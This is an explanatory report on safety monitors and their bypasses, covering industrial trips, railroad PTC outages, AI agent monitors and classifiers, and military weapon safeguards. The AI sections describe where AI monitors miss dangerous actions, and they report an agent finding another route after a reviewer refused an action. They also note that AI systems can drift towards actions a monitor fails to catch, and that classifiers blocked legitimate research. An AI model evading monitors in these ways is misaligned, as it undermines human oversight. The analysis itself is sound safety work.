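If a monitor in the middle of the SIL 2 range is bypassed for 3.7 days a year, it protects the plant no better than a SIL 1 monitor. If demands are five times as frequent during a bypass, the monitor misses 5.3% of them. Halving the bypass time would cut that to 3%, while a monitor that never failed but was bypassed for the same 3.7 days would still miss 4.9%.

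### How to manage a bypass

A permit should state who wants the bypass, why, which monitor it affects, what will protect people in the meantime and when the bypass will end. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposal would require similar detail from a railroad that wants to disable PTC temporarily, including a safety analysis and evidence that the outage is as short and limited as possible. Railroads already need approval for planned outages. In February 2026, the agency invited comments on a Chicago-area commuter railroad's request to disable PTC twice while it maintained its network and replaced firewall hardware.

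The substitute safeguard should address the danger the monitor normally guards against. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a train whose positive train control (PTC) fails during a trip generally may not exceed 40 miles per hour where there is no block signal system, which keeps trains apart by dividing the track into sections. A train at 40 miles per hour needs about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 80, so the driver has a better chance of stopping without help. In a chemical plant, the substitute might be an operator who watches an independent pressure gauge and can close the valve by hand. This works only if a person has time to respond before harm occurs.

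Bypasses should also end automatically. A technician may forget to switch a monitor back on at the end of a long shift, whereas a timer restores protection by default. In December 2025 two Florida railroads lost the servers that supported their PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate* records their applications, dated 5 December, to keep running trains. The permission came with speed limits and expired just before midnight on 8 December, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

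The 2024 proposal would also make a bypass less convenient the longer it lasts. After a widespread failure, trains could run for 24 hours under the speed limits that apply when the system fails during a trip. They would then have to slow to restricted speed, at which a driver must be able to stop within half the distance he can see. The regulator wants this to push railroads and their suppliers to repair the system quickly. Ending the bypass automatically is simpler, but it could be dangerous if the monitor is still broken and would shut down something that has to keep running. In such cases, it is better to tighten the restrictions in steps.

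Everyone who relies on the monitor needs to know when it is off. Two of the railroad employees whom Hooey and colleagues interviewed expected PTC to alert them to a temporary speed restriction, even though the restriction was inside a planned outage that was listed in their bulletins and that their crew had discussed before leaving. They never received the alert. In another case, a driver did not realise that the mechanical department had cut out the system. A notice read hours earlier is easy to forget, so the display that people use while they work should keep showing that the monitor is bypassed.

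Finally, engineers should treat each bypass as a defect report on the monitor. The formula for when a bypass is worthwhile includes three things they can change: the number of false trips, the losses each one causes and the time a reset takes. Railroads must complete the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, where they attribute cut-outs to the locomotive, trackside equipment, communications, central computers or a component outside PTC. If most cut-outs come from one source, the railroad can repair that first.

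The same form can also show the monitor's benefit. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains that railroads also report how often PTC intervened and could reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident. Sharing these cases with crews would give them something to weigh against the false trips they remember. However, the railroads make this judgement themselves, and, as in the defibrillator trial, some correct trips may prevent nothing.

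### Does strict control drive bypasses out of sight?

Someone who needs three signatures to bypass a faulty sensor at two in the morning may use a piece of wire without approval instead. Recorded bypasses would fall while the risk rose, because a hidden bypass has no time limit, no substitute safeguard and no warning on the display.

Suppose a strict permit system leads to 20 hidden bypasses a year, each lasting two weeks. Monitors would be off for a total of 280 days. If a quicker system replaced these with 100 recorded bypasses of four hours each, the total would be about 17 days, although the record would look much worse. A manager who rewards low numbers of recorded bypasses would encourage the more dangerous system.

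The objection is a good argument against making bypasses slow to obtain, but a weaker one against time limits and a visible status, which add little work for someone with a legitimate reason. A sensible system lets the person on shift start a short bypass quickly, with a substitute safeguard in place, and requires an independent person to approve any extension. But if a dangerous event during a bypass could kill people within seconds and no substitute would be fast enough, the operation should stop until someone has repaired the monitor.

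Some bypasses will stay hidden even when permits are quick, so a plant also has to look for them. Inspectors can compare wiring and thresholds with the approved design, then check whether the bypasses they find are in the log. If only four of ten are logged, the log probably omits more than half of all bypasses. People are more likely to help with the search if they can report a bypass without punishment and the plant then repairs the monitor that prompted it.

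## Monitors for learned controllers and language-model agents

An engineer specifies the pressure at which a pressure trip should act, so an inspector can check it. AI monitors often have no such threshold to enforce. Their designers have tried three approaches, which differ mainly in how much of the limit people can specify beforehand.

| Design | What the monitor reads | When it trips |
|---|---|---|
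| Fixed limits around a learned controller | Measurements such as distance, heading and speed | The system nears a set limit, or the controller departs from a written specification |
| Learned failure predictor | The controller's internal activity or its recent actions | A score for likely failure passes a threshold |
| Classifier | A conversation, or a proposed action and the user's request | A second model judges the text or action unacceptable |

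### Fixed limits

The X-62A's safety trips and Guardrails both enforce fixed limits. A more recent example comes from ACAS X, the planned successor to the airliner system TCAS. ACAS X takes its advice from a precomputed table that gives the best manoeuvre for each combination of distance, heading, speed and time to closest approach. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, which could steer one aircraft towards another.

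Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a remedy on simplified versions of the system. They ran each network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if there is no entry there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With its correction table, the horizontal version was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original, and the vertical version was more than ten times smaller. The monitor adds only a table lookup to each decision, so its main requirement is memory.

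This monitor has no false trips or missed demands on the entries in the table, because it overrides the network exactly where the network's output differs from the table. The guarantee does not cover conditions that fall between entries, and the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. The monitor would also preserve any mistake in the original table.

### Predicting a robot's failure

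Nobody can write such a table for a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. The arm might grip a block loosely, drop it out of reach and keep grasping for it until time runs out.

Researchers train monitors to recognise a coming failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes several. SAFE predicts failure from the controller's internal representations. FIPER checks for unfamiliar situations and uncertainty about the next movement, using thresholds set from successful attempts. CheckVLA tests whether any of a fixed set of repairs could still save the task.

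The monitors need different amounts of computation. Counting the steps since the arm last made progress takes almost none, and a monitor like SAFE reuses numbers that the controller has already computed. Another method has the controller generate eight possible next movements at every check and measures how much they differ.

Researchers usually score these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. RESCUE examines what happens after the alarm, which AUROC does not measure.

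### What an alarm is worth

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two robot controllers through 1,562 simulated attempts at various tasks, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted it from those points 128,340 times. In some restarts the controller simply continued. In others the arm first followed a short recovery script, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away. Comparing the outcomes showed how much each response could have achieved at each moment.

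They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%. One controller failed 66 times on the harder tasks. Of those failures, 14 included a recoverable state if the controller continued, but 34 did if it could also use the script. For a deliberately weakened version of the controller, the script reduced the number of failures that included a recoverable state from 50 of 51 to 43. The safe set depends on the fallback, as it did for the car that could steer as well as brake.

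A monitor can also stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. To compare this with never intervening, the researchers measured every cost in resets and set the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1 resets. The break-even false-trip rate is then

f = p / (1 − p) × dS / F

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, S is the saving from stopping a failure early and F is the cost of stopping an attempt that would have succeeded.

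In the test of the monitor that counted steps without progress, 13.7% of attempts failed (p), and the monitor caught 88% of those failures (d). It tripped at step 133 on average, and failed attempts ran until step 220, so each correct trip saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 times the length of a reset. A false trip wasted about 1.24 times the length of a reset, because the robot had to reset and repeat a task it was about to finish. The monitor therefore saved time overall only if it stopped no more than 1% of successful attempts. By the earlier threshold rule, a reset was worthwhile only when failure was at least 93% likely.

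The researchers set the monitor's threshold to stop 5% of successful attempts, but in the test it stopped 7.25%. The monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task compared with having no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it falsely stopped no more than about 3% of successful attempts.

The monitors did much better on conventional tests. Five such tests, each applied to 15 combinations of monitor and test data, gave 75 results, of which 61 were passes. Three of the tests were versions of AUROC, one combined accuracy with speed, and one checked whether alarms came while the task was still recoverable. The monitors passed none of 15 when the test was whether acting on their alarms was better overall than never intervening.

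Some of the good scores came from a quirk of the data. Every failure ended at the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted steps achieved a perfect AUROC. When the researchers corrected for this, the AUROC of the monitor that counted steps without progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The SAFE-style monitor separated failures from successes well, but its threshold did not work as intended on new tasks. The researchers aimed for false trips on 5% of successful attempts and got 26.5%.

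When alarms started the recovery script, a better fallback than a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on the two main sets of tasks, no monitor was clearly cheaper than never intervening. The SAFE-style monitor did cost less than never intervening in some tests with weakened controllers, which failed more often.

The 61 and the zero come from overlapping tests, so they are not 90 independent pieces of evidence. More importantly, a failed attempt in these simulations wasted only time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a timely trip prevented that damage, the break-even rate for the step-counting monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. RESCUE is therefore strong evidence against choosing a monitor by its detection score, but it does not show that robots are better off without monitors.

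### Stopping coding agents early

Coding agents also waste tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on tasks they will not complete. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) presents a monitor that can stop 68% of failing runs and save 49% of all tokens, if the developer accepts that it will also stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The developer can then use the saved tokens for restarts.

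Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built a simpler monitor from a state machine, a map of which kinds of action follow which. Their software builds the map by labelling each step of earlier runs, for instance as a search or an edit, and recording every transition between steps. For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, the map has only 25 states. The monitor follows a new run on the map and trips if the agent spends too much of its time in loops. Following a whole run takes 0.006 milliseconds and needs no additional AI model.

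The threshold determines how much looping the monitor tolerates. Precision is the share of stopped runs that would have failed. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the share of test runs that failed (84.3%).

| Loop threshold | Failures caught | Precision | Average point of trip | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 59% of the run | 0% |
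| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 47% | 37% |
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 39% | 71% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor's precision is 86.4%, only 2.1 points higher than if it stopped every run. It catches most failures at that setting largely because it stops most runs, including about 71% of the successful ones. Cho and colleagues suggest using it to alert a person, who would receive an alert on about five runs in six at this threshold.

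The highest threshold is more useful for automatic trips because it produced no false ones. But the test contained only about 63 successful runs, so the actual rate of false trips could still be nearly 5%. With some other agents, a related version of the monitor did no better than stopping runs at random. Its precision was 31% on a retail customer-service task and 16% on another set of coding tasks.

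### Limiting false trips over a whole run

A monitor with a 1% chance of a false trip at each of an agent's 500 steps would wrongly stop more than 99% of good runs if the errors were independent. The user cares about the chance of a false trip at any point in the run.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, limit that chance by treating the evidence as a series of bets. They first learn a set of simple rules from past runs, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action. At each step the rules either fire or do not. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

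e^(λX) / (1 − q + qe^λ)

where X is 1 if the rules fire and 0 if they do not, q is a reference rate of firing, and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor trips when the stake reaches 1/α.

If the rules fire with probability at most q at each step, the stake does not grow on average. A gambler in such a game has at most a 1% chance of turning 1 into 100, however long the game lasts. Setting α to 0.01 therefore limits the chance of a false trip to 1% over the whole run.

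In the experiment, q was 0.78 and λ was about 0.328. The stake rose by 6.5% on each step when the rules fired and fell by 23% on each step when they didn't. It would take 73 firings in a row to reach 100, or about 190 steps if the rules fired 88% of the time. If they fired 68% of the time, the stake would shrink towards zero. The monitor is slow by design, so it is much better suited to catching wasted effort than to stopping a single destructive command.

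Chen and colleagues allowed for 10% of successful runs containing more firing than the reference rate permits, which raises the basic limit on false trips to about 11%. The full guarantee is looser because it also accounts for learning the rules from a limited sample. It assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so it could fail if the developer changed the agent or its tasks.

In a test on 120 runs of a small coding model, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and saved 34% of tokens. The false-trip rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%. The agent completed 19 tasks instead of 22 and used about 24% fewer tokens per completed task. This tradeoff is worthwhile if someone can easily rerun the lost tasks.

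### Classifiers for a model's answers

Safety classifiers screen conversations with a language model and block answers that could help someone cause serious harm. Failing to block a harmful answer can matter far more here than blocking a harmless one, but the classifiers also have to check enormous numbers of ordinary conversations.

An early monitoring system from the AI company Anthropic added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company reduced both figures. A classifier that reads each answer together with the question was more reliable, but used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. The company then put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only about 10% of the traffic. This and other improvements cut the compute by a factor of 5.4.

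The final version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that needs little computation because it reads the model's internal activity. This version flags 0.05% of requests and uses 40 times less compute than the single classifier, or very roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model. Both the 0.38% and the 0.05% include any correct refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which a probe settles the clear cases and a language model examines the rest.

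A developer can still choose to accept many false trips. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company later added a classifier to close a gap in its cybersecurity safeguards, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 at first blocked almost every biology query. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut these trips by about 85% in August, though professional research on subjects such as virology remained blocked.

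This margin is easier to tolerate because a blocked request usually falls back to a less capable model, so most users still get an answer. But the loss in performance can be large in specialised work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% when independent testers triggered its safeguards.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents have traditionally relied on their users as monitors. The agent asks for permission before running a command that could do damage. The user knows what the task requires and can refuse, but may face hundreds of these requests a day.

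Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the commands it asks to run. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to rare, substantial decisions than to frequent, small ones.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, found similar rules among its own staff. OpenAI also writes that it let its automatic code reviewer miss some problems in return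 for fewer false alarms, because a slow or noisy system "will be bypassed".

Anthropic also tested approval fatigue. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. That could explain the low overall rate, but it does not easily explain the decline.

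### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier in place of most permission prompts, and became the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the action, this time reasoning before it decides.

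| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false trips but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure. Using two stages also saves computation, because most actions need only the first stage's one-word answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a small effect on speed and cost but gives no figures.

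A false trip rarely stops the work, because the agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. At a false-trip rate of 0.4%, false trips alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 checked actions.

OpenAI's version relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under the old system. Instead, a second agent reviewed them and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

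The reviewer caught 90.3% of simulated cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. This figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's because the companies used different cases. The seven refusals also cannot serve as a false-trip rate, since some were probably correct.

In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers were shown. This is strong evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than a tired user does. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 2.4% of those with automatic approval and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

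### Where the classical assumptions fail

The methods in earlier sections assume that engineers can define the safe set. They can do so for aircraft on collision courses, which is why the correction table for ACAS X comes with a guarantee. But whether a coding agent's action is safe often depends on what the user authorised. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had detected the danger in most cases but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

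Biology has a similar problem, because making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Some limits are still easy to define. For instance, Claude Code's automatic mode has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

Engineers also need the demand rate to calculate how often a monitor will let harm through. A pressurised tank may have decades of records, but an agent's demand rate changes with its model, its tasks and its user. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, which is why Anthropic had only 52 real cases and OpenAI had to create artificial ones. Better performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to the demand rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that their reliability had improved much less than their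 accuracy.

Even if the demand rate were known, the results would be modest by industrial standards. A monitor that misses 17% of demands does not meet even SIL 1, which allows at most 10% to be missed. OpenAI's reviewer would barely meet SIL 1, and only on simulated cases.

A developer can combine weak monitors into a strong one if their errors are independent, but in Anthropic's study the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053. The testers caught six of those, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier picked up partly different signs of harm, so the two together were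 more reliable than either alone.

The inputs to an AI monitor keep changing, whereas a pressure transmitter measures the same quantity every year. The SAFE-style monitor's false-trip rate rose to five times its target on new tasks. Developers first ran the Gemini probes on ordinary long conversations in the final test, after training the probes and choosing their settings. Some patterns of behaviour are more stable. Cho and colleagues found that one state machine could describe how four different language models behaved on the same customer-service tasks, which suggests that an agent's tools and tasks shape its sequence of actions more than the model does. A developer who replaces the model may therefore be able to keep a monitor's state machine, but should still measure the monitor's error rates again.

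Finally, unlike a tank with a pressure trip, an AI system can change its behaviour in response to its monitor. If it learns from blocked actions, or tries again after one, it may drift towards actions the monitor fails to catch.

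## Monitoring military AI

In war, an enemy may learn what trips a monitor and trigger it on purpose, for example by jamming a drone's radio link so that the drone abandons its attack. A false trip can also leave people undefended during an attack. How much either problem matters depends on what the military uses the AI for.

The table compares four uses. The times are rough, and the last row gives the bypass that seems most likely.

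| | Uncrewed aircraft in flight | Missile defense | Strike drone that loses its link | Targeting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days |
| What a trip leaves exposed | Usually only the mission | The people under attack | The mission, and sometimes troops waiting for support | Often nothing, unless the target is about to move |
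| Fallback | Turn away, then circle or fly home | Hold fire | Break off the attack | Hold the recommendation until someone has checked it |
| Who can override a trip | The remote operator, if there is time | The battery's crew | Nobody until the link returns | The commander |
| Likely bypass | Redrawing the geofence | Leaving the system in automatic mode | Letting the drone continue alone | Approving targets without reading the evidence |

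### Uncrewed aircraft

Flight safety is the most familiar of these problems, since Auto GCAS and the X-62A's safety trips already deal with versions of it. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft drifts towards a crewed one 500 metres away, and the gap closes at 50 m/s. The time to harm is 10 seconds. An illustrative budget shows who can use it:

| Stage | Monitor on board | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the drift | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
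| Delay on the radio link | – | 1.5 s |
| Deciding | 0.1 s | 4 s |
| Moving the controls | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Turning clear | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 5 s | 10.4 s |

The operator of an uncrewed aircraft would react slightly too late, so the onboard monitor must be able to halt the AI without the operator's approval. The aircraft can turn harder than a human body could withstand, but it has no safety pilot to take over after the monitor trips. The fallback therefore has to keep the aircraft safe until the operator has worked out what happened.

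The right threshold for intervening depends on what is nearby. The monitor should rarely intervene when a cheap drone is alone over empty desert, where a crash may do less harm than an abandoned mission, but it should intervene early beside a crewed aircraft or over a town. A planner can redraw a geofence that gets in the way, and this looks like routine mission planning, so someone else should approve any change that brings the aircraft closer to people.

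### Missile defense

A missile defense system classifies the objects on its radar and either recommends a launch or fires by itself. A monitor for such a system has to stop it from firing at friendly or harmless objects.

Suppose a ballistic missile is detected 90 kilometres away, travelling at 1,500 m/s, and will hit in 60 seconds. The radar takes 10 seconds to establish its track. The interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the missile and must do so at least 10 seconds before impact. It must therefore launch within 35 seconds of detection, which leaves 25 seconds for all checks. One person might complete them for one missile, but would have only five seconds for each if five arrived together.

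An automatic check can easily fit into the time available. In well under a second, a computer can compare a track with the flight plans of friendly aircraft and look for a reply to the electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The check can still be wrong, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder gives no reply.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's operators sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defense.

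The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad, covering many types used around the world rather than being tailored to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

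A person made the final decision, but almost all of their information came from the computer. The crew had the authority to override the classification but little reason to do so.

Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

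Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes this last shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning to prepare for a possible engagement. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

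Standing down was a crude kind of trip because it blocked every launch, including correct ones, until someone reversed it. If ordering and readying the launchers took 15 of the 25 seconds in the earlier example, only 10 would remain to check the target. The reset was also dangerous because one action both ended the standby and released the weapon. A safer design would return the system to a mode in which each launch needs a separate command.

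In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Over 30 days, it counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With about 60 batteries operating, Patriot had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were five million such observations and the system mistook one in a million for a missile, it would report five false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and more than a third of its missile reports would be wrong. In fact, two of the 11 engagements that ended in an interception were against friendly aircraft.

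The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and stepping in at the rare moment when it errs. His argument supports adding an independent automatic check, because telling the crew to be more vigilant doesn't give them more time or a better display.

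### Strike drones that lose their link

Most military drones still need a human operator connected by radio. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link a critical weakness. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. Russia has come closest to a drone that can operate without one, but nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles the whole mission alone.

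A drone with some autonomy that loses contact with its operator can break off its attack, wait for the link to return, or carry on. Suppose it loses contact while flying at 40 m/s towards a vehicle two kilometres away, and can still turn aside until it is 200 metres from the target. It then has 45 seconds to regain contact. A monitor that aborts after two seconds without a signal would turn a brief interruption into a failed mission. One that waits the full 45 seconds avoids most of these unnecessary aborts, as long as the drone can abort on its own.

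If a bus stops beside the vehicle during those 45 seconds, the drone's cameras may record it, but the operator cannot see the picture and only software can interpret it. Little may have changed around a fixed target that an operator has already approved, such as a radar site, but approval for a vehicle in a town goes out of date within seconds. The time limit should therefore depend on how quickly the target's surroundings can change.

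Units will likely bypass the monitor by letting drones continue after losing contact. Units that lose half their drones to jamming have an obvious reason to do this, and each loss is more visible than the rare mistaken strike that an abort would have prevented.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

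The second option is unavailable when the link is lost. Under this rule, a drone may then continue if it can still strike the approved radar site within its time and area. If the site is empty and the drone would have to search elsewhere, it must stop. The original 2012 version of the directive also dealt with lost links directly. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not allowed to respond to a lost link by choosing targets that no authorised person had selected.

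The rule relies on the weapon to detect that an engagement has departed from what people intended. A clock and a navigation system can enforce limits on time and place, but no such limit would have revealed that the Patriot's computer had misidentified the Tornado. The aircraft was inside the area that the Patriot was defending, and the engagement finished on time.

The directive treats missile defense more permissively than most autonomous weapons. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement. The exemption makes sense given how little time there is to respond, but the 2003 crews also counted as supervisors.

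In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the latest revision dated from January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, the legal forum Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten definitions that people routinely confuse.

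Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he noted that the existing directive requires weapons to allow for termination and to withstand enemy manipulation, and warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to remove either requirement, and it calls for AI that is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. It also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and people can reasonably disagree about which barriers are unnecessary.

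### The Pentagon's test guidebook

The directive does not specify how engineers should build the power to intervene. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends runtime assurance as one method. It describes a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous system, meaning software that always responds the same way to the same inputs, with the authority to intervene when the system approaches a limit. This is essentially the Simplex design, and it suits the "black box" components that the guidebook lists among the main difficulties of testing.

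The guidebook's list of drawbacks omits false trips, in which the wrapper acts without cause. This is a serious gap, because a test team working from the list would check that the wrapper acts when it should but might never measure its false trip rate. Measuring that rate takes a lot of flying, since a team needs about 300 flight hours without a false trip to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 hours.

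The guidebook also lists runtime assurance as a method for carrying out tests. On a test range, a false trip means repeating a flight, so a cautious threshold is sensible. In combat, the same trip could make a mission fail or leave a convoy without cover. If the wrapper goes into service with its test settings, crews may learn to switch it off, as F-16 pilots did with their early ground warnings. Testers should therefore set the threshold again for operational use and record the false trips at the new setting.

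### Should anything be able to stop a weapon in combat?

Some soldiers might prefer a weapon with no monitor at all. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Combat moves too fast for anything to check a weapon before it acts.
2. An enemy can trigger any mechanism that is able to stop a weapon.
3. A stopped weapon leaves its own side undefended, which is worse than an occasional wrong engagement.
4. Therefore nothing should be able to stop a weapon once combat has begun.

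*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that AI handles information at a scale and speed no human team can match, which shortens the time needed for decisions. It also warns that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in unfamiliar conditions, because developers train them instead of programming them. CSIS argues that indefinite caution also has drawbacks because Russia learns from every engagement, but it calls for risk assessment to accompany each expansion of autonomy.

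Some engagements move too fast for people to intervene, but automatic monitors can check a location or an IFF reply in milliseconds. A high rate of fire also does not always mean a short deadline for each decision, as the figures on targeting below show.

Enemies can trip some monitors. A drone that aborts whenever it loses its link, for example, gives them a reason to jam it. But a monitor that relies on the drone's own clock and inertial sensors needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam, and a coded stop command is harder to forge than an uncoded one. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that nobody can stop, by deceiving it into attacking its own side. Gallego (2026) raises this possibility in his letter. If the United States could lose its bases in an allied country over a friendly-fire incident, an adversary has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one.

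A rough formula shows how much enemy interference a monitor can tolerate. Let q be the share of engagements that would be wrong, d the share of those that the monitor stops, B the harm from a wrong engagement and C the cost of losing a correct one. If the enemy can trip the monitor in a fraction j of engagements, and other false trips are rare, the monitor is worth having when

qdB > jC

Suppose one engagement in 200 would be wrong and the monitor stops 80% of those. If hitting a school or a friendly unit is 50 times as bad as losing a correct strike, the monitor is worth having unless the enemy can trip it in more than 20% of engagements. For a battery under missile attack, losing a correct launch may be worse than making a mistaken one, because the missile could kill many more people. If a mistaken launch is only a tenth as bad, the limit falls to 0.04%, or to about 1.5% at the 2003 rate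 of two wrong engagements in 11.

The premise about lost defense is therefore strong for missile defense and weak for most attacks. If a missile battery holds fire, the people it protects may be killed, while a strike drone that turns back usually loses one opportunity. Strikes requested by troops under fire are in between, because they are attacks but the troops depend on them.

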